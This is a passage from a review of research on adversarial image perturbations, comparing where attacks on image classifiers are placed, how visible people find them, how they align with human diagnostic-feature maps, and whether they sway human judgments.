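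Despite these figures, a good position may still help an attack that uses the better update rule, but measuring its effect would require running the same rule in other positions. Without that comparison, the gap of 90 percentage points is evidence that the complete method works, but not that its way of choosing a position helps.

Attacks confined to a very small patch succeeded less often and distorted the patched area more, at least on the metrics. When the patch covered 2% of the image, the attack succeeded on 72.2% of photographs and structural similarity inside the patch was 0.640. At 14%, success rose to 99.4% and similarity to 0.970. This counts against confining a perturbation to a tiny feature such as an animal's eyes, unless the network is exceptionally sensitive there.

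The human results also confirm that an image can score well as a whole despite visible local damage. On the four networks tested, MPGD's average structural similarity over the whole image was 0.94 or 0.95, yet participants picked out its patches almost every time.

### What each study held constant

The studies can't simply be counted for or against the background, because each compared different things.

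| Study | Main comparison | Perturbation size | Success at fooling the network | Who or what judged visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Small foreground limit with a much larger background limit | Unequal by design | Measured but not equalised | A gaze model |
| Göpfert and colleagues | Whole image against complex areas | Not equalised | Same 99% certainty for both | 35 people |
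| Quan and colleagues | Ordinary against weighted l2 norm | Equal only in the single illustration | Both had to produce a chosen label | Image metrics |
| *IAP* | New patch attack against MPGD | Not equalised | Similar on three of four networks | 28 people with a machine-learning background |
| Li and colleagues | Different patterns on a car | Not equalised | Not equalised | 126 people, with recorded gaze |

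Göpfert and colleagues come closest to fairly comparing equally successful attacks. Sen and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation, but none of the tests with people did. None of those tests separated the effect of salience from that of texture either. The studies that placed attacks by texture didn't record where people looked, and the one study that recorded gaze always put the attack on the car.

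The results for complex areas and for the cat's eyes can both be true. The area around an eye probably has high local entropy, so Göpfert and colleagues' map would often include it. Their attack could still be harder to see on average because it avoided large smooth areas, even if the changes near the eyes were among the easiest to notice. We can't tell whether this happened, because their participants judged whole images and didn't identify which changes they noticed.

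Strength maps would make it fairly easy to separate the effects of attention and texture. Researchers could record where people look in a set of photographs and measure texture with something better than entropy. They could then make four masks of equal area for each photograph, one for each combination of attended or unattended and smooth or textured. Running the same attack in each mask until the network reaches the same certainty would allow a comparison at equal success. Rescaling the finished perturbations to a common l2 norm would allow a comparison at equal size, although some would then no longer fool the network. People would need to judge both sets with and without the original beside them.

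## Surveys of many models: whether perturbations fall on the features people use

In the last two sections, attackers chose a region and then built a perturbation for it. Linsley and colleagues instead let attacks on 283 networks change any pixel, then compared where the changes ended up with the parts of the picture that people use to recognise the object. Because their survey compares networks rather than regions, it can show which classifiers draw an attack towards an animal's face and which draw it towards the background, but it can't directly show where a change is harder to see.

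### Maps of diagnostic features

The data on which features people use come from an online game called ClickMe. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) explains that players highlight the parts that identify an object to teach a neural network, presented as a virtual student, to recognise it. The highlights become a map of each pixel's importance. Different players produced very similar maps, and the highlighted parts helped people classify objects more than parts that stand out from their surroundings. The maps tend to emphasise animals' faces, the wheels and fronts of cars, and the wings and cockpits of aircraft. Researchers still use them as a benchmark, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

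ClickMe maps record which parts of an image people consider diagnostic, not where they look. The two probably coincide in most animal photographs, but a result based on these maps is only indirect evidence about attention.

Linsley and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs that had such maps, each from a different ImageNet category, and searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed each network's answer. They compared the perturbation's location with the human map using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels once by importance in the map and once by how much the attack changed them. If no two pixels tie, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks and n is the number of pixels. The table shows an invented example with five pixels.

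| Pixel | Rank by importance to people | Attack A, in levels | Rank | Attack B, in levels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Flank | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ear | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Eye | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Attacks A and B have the same l2 norm, which measures only the size of a perturbation, but A's correlation with the human map is 0.9 and B's is −0.9. The correlation measures only location, so A's would stay at 0.9 if the attack were ten times as strong.

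The correlation is based on a ranking in which every pixel counts equally, so the order of tiny changes across a wide background can affect the correlation more than a few large changes on a face. A correlation of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean that 38% of a perturbation falls on diagnostic features.

### Larger perturbations in less important places

Across the survey, networks that classified ordinary photographs more accurately needed larger perturbations on average (rank correlation 0.70), but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (rank correlation −0.53).

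Two networks illustrate the second trend. For MixNet-L, which was 78.98% accurate, the perturbations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the human maps. For a version of EVA, the most accurate network in the survey at 89.57%, the average was −0.15, so the attack tended to make larger changes to pixels that were less important to people. Linsley and colleagues report that it mainly affected the background.

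Much of this may reflect a shift from convolutional networks to vision transformers. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image, while vision transformers divide it into patches and combine information from all of them at every stage. Fooling the transformers took larger perturbations on average, and the convolutional networks' perturbations matched the human maps better. Many of the 283 networks were also variants of the same few designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 283 unrelated designs would.

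Some of the apparent increase in tolerance may also come from larger images. Each network received images prepared in its own way, and the EVA model takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The same change per value gives an l2 norm 1.5 times as large on such an image as on one of 224 by 224. The rank correlation for location doesn't grow with image size in this way, and it also depended less on the method of attack. In the earlier comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the location scores and 0.71 for the sizes.

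### What the survey assumes about viewers

Linsley and colleagues argue that a defender should want successful perturbations to be large and to fall on diagnostic features. They reason that a large change to a monkey's face would be easy to detect and would probably affect people as it affects the network. A change elsewhere, however large, might escape attention or look like a harmless fault in the image. In the extreme case, a network might withstand everything except an enormous change to one pixel at the edge of the picture, which nobody would notice.

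The survey didn't show the attacked images to any observers, so it didn't test these claims about people. Its conclusions about detectability are based on the sizes and locations of the perturbations and a few printed examples.

Sen and colleagues' thresholds showed that a perturbation's size is weak evidence of its visibility when the patterns differ. EVA's larger perturbations therefore aren't necessarily easier to see than MixNet-L's. Location is also ambiguous evidence. The comparison around the cat's eyes supports the idea that people notice changes to diagnostic features sooner, but fur on a face can hide grain that would be obvious against a plain sky.

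Viewers might also notice noise in the background but dismiss it as a camera fault. To test this, researchers would have to ask people both whether they saw a change and whether they thought someone had tampered with the picture.

### Training networks to use the same features

Linsley and colleagues also tested 14 networks trained with a method called the neural harmonizer. Besides penalising wrong labels, as ordinary training does, the harmonizer penalises differences between the human map and the network's map of how strongly each pixel affects its output. It compares the two maps at several levels of blur, so a network can match the general area of a face before it matches the eyes.

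Successful perturbations for these networks matched the human maps better than those for any other network in the survey. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture untouched. The average perturbation size was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet50 and 23.95 for a ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate.

The better match in location is unsurprising, because an l2 attack puts most of its change where the network's output is most sensitive, and the harmonizer trains that sensitivity to follow the human maps. Still, the result shows that the effect of the training carries over to new photographs and persists after the search for a successful attack. The larger perturbations are more interesting, since they weren't a direct goal of the training.

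A harmonized network makes it harder for an attacker to choose which region to change. The smallest change that works falls on the features people use, and a change anywhere else would have to be larger. Whether people would then notice the attack more often depends on the same untested assumptions about how sensitive they are to changes in each region.

### Newer surveys

The 2023 ranking of individual networks is now mainly of historical interest, but later work has found similar trends. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues (2025) again found that more accurate networks needed larger perturbations, which fell less on the features people use. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and harmonization both made the necessary perturbations larger and moved them closer to the features people use, but only the harmonized networks kept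 their accuracy on ordinary images. Largely the same team produced the 2023 ranking, so these results are useful but not independent confirmation.

Comparisons that don't involve attacks support the same conclusion. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study that compared the saliency maps of 84 networks with ClickMe maps. DenseNet121 matched best, but its match was only 38% as strong as the average agreement between people, and networks more accurate than DenseNet121 matched less well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* reports that accurate networks increasingly rely on background textures and even labels in the picture. An attacker would have good reason to change such features, whether or not people use them.

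A broader survey gives less support to the idea that making a network more human-like protects it. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 144 networks on 105 benchmarks, which covered similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. It also measured how often each network still gave the right answer under a combination of four attacks. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 6% of the variation between networks when each value could change by a quarter of a level, and almost none at limits of half a level and one level. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 networks, the first figure was 7.1%.

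Some individual benchmarks, especially those on texture and shape, predicted resistance much better. Higher scores on others were associated with lower resistance. The term "human-like" is therefore too broad to predict whether a network will be hard to fool.

These results don't contradict the survey by Linsley and colleagues, because Hoak and colleagues didn't measure where the perturbations fell. They also kept the perturbations so small that they would hardly be visible.

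### Object shapes in averaged perturbations

A perturbation for a single network usually looks like noise, even when magnified. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* tests whether this noise hides recognisable parts of the object. For each of 270 networks, the researchers attacked ten copies of the same photograph, each with slightly different random noise added, and then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Noise specific to one network tends to cancel in the average, while changes that many networks share remain.

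They did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes and showed people the magnified averages without the photographs. Twelve participants judged each set of 50, choosing from the 20 class names. Average accuracy was 80.7% after the highest and lowest scores in each set were removed, compared with 5% for guessing. The averages often resembled a faint negative of the original object. Adding such a pattern to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object.

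When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, the averaged perturbations sometimes added features instead. A Siamese cat gained orange fur and stronger stripes when the target was a tiger, and a hen gained a larger, redder crest when the target was a cock. The classes in these examples are closely related. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed between networks and the features tended to cancel.

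The researchers also split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. They set every change to the same size, about 5 levels, and tested the two parts on four networks. The object part reduced average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered a larger area and so had a slightly larger l2 norm.

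Perturbing the background more strongly still lowered accuracy less than perturbing the object. In a version without the added random noise, accuracy stayed above 61% when the background changed by about 25 levels, but fell below 40% when the object changed by about 5. This is clearer evidence than Dai and colleagues' results that attacking the object takes a smaller change for the same success. However, the researchers built each perturbation for the whole image and then cut it in two. An attack designed for the background from the start might work better, as Dai and colleagues' search confined to the background did on most photographs.

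The four test networks are old convolutional designs. If newer, more accurate classifiers depend less on the features people use, an attack may gain less from targeting the object than these results suggest. EVA's negative correlation makes this plausible, but testing it would require running both kinds of attack on the same recent networks.

The participants could name the averages when they saw each pattern magnified and on its own. This doesn't show that they could see the same pattern added to a photograph at a strength of 5 levels, where the object's own contrast and texture could mask it.

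### Whether perturbations sway people

If perturbations contain features that people recognise, they might make people more likely to make the same mistake as the network. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 participants, using the brief displays and two-way choices described earlier. They blurred the images towards the edges to imitate the eye, then attacked ten networks at once, allowing changes of up to 32 levels.

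A perturbation might cause errors just by damaging the picture, so the researchers also tested each perturbation turned upside down before it was added. Inverting it preserved its norm but removed almost all of its effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In the cat and dog task, for example, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the inverted one.

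In another test, neither available answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation designed to make networks classify it as a dog, then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which damage to the image can't explain by itself. When the researchers divided the answers by speed, the bias was significant only among the faster ones.

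Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes. Each participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed each version towards a different label, such as "cat" or "truck". Some of their questions seemed absurd, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

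When perturbations were limited to 2 levels, people picked the version that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, and a network that the researchers hadn't used to build the perturbations picked it on 85.3%. If both guessed whenever the perturbation had no effect, it determined about 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. The effect on people was reliable across almost 400 participants, and it grew as the limit rose to 16 levels.

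Earlier experiments had left people more room to guess. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people could often predict how a network would label strange images, including collages and patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes how much this reveals about shared vision. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers, since people could often guess from a superficial clue such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues asked two different questions about the same pair of images, which makes that explanation less likely, because people who preferred the clearer or less damaged picture would have chosen it for both questions.

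People name the original object correctly in most of these images. Even at 16 levels, participants in the 2023 study made few errors when classifying a single picture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a stronger effect, in which common attacks on state-of-the-art networks produced images that also fooled people. Some successful attacks may therefore change what the picture shows.

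### Influence without detection

A perturbation can be noticeable without changing anyone's answer, as Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations generally were when people had unlimited time. It can also influence an answer without the viewer reporting a change. In the 2023 study, participants who saw perturbations of 2 levels weren't asked whether either picture had been altered, so a detection rate can't be calculated from their choices.

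Those choices show that the participants' visual systems picked up some difference between the pictures. Otherwise, they couldn't have favoured the intended version more than half the time. But the effect changed about one choice in 25, so participants could easily have failed to identify altered images when asked.

In a control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues separated influence from visible damage more directly by comparing a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same norm and pattern but lines up differently with the photograph. People judged the images with the original perturbation to be more distorted. In a further analysis, however, perceived distortion didn't explain which image people thought looked more like the target.

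This complicates the claim that an attack on diagnostic features defeats itself. If a change to a cat's face makes both the network and a person label the image a dog, a benchmark that requires the true label to stay the same may not count it as an adversarial success. But the change may still satisfy an attacker who has to get past both a classifier and an inspector, because the inspector sees a dog and has no reason to report anything wrong.
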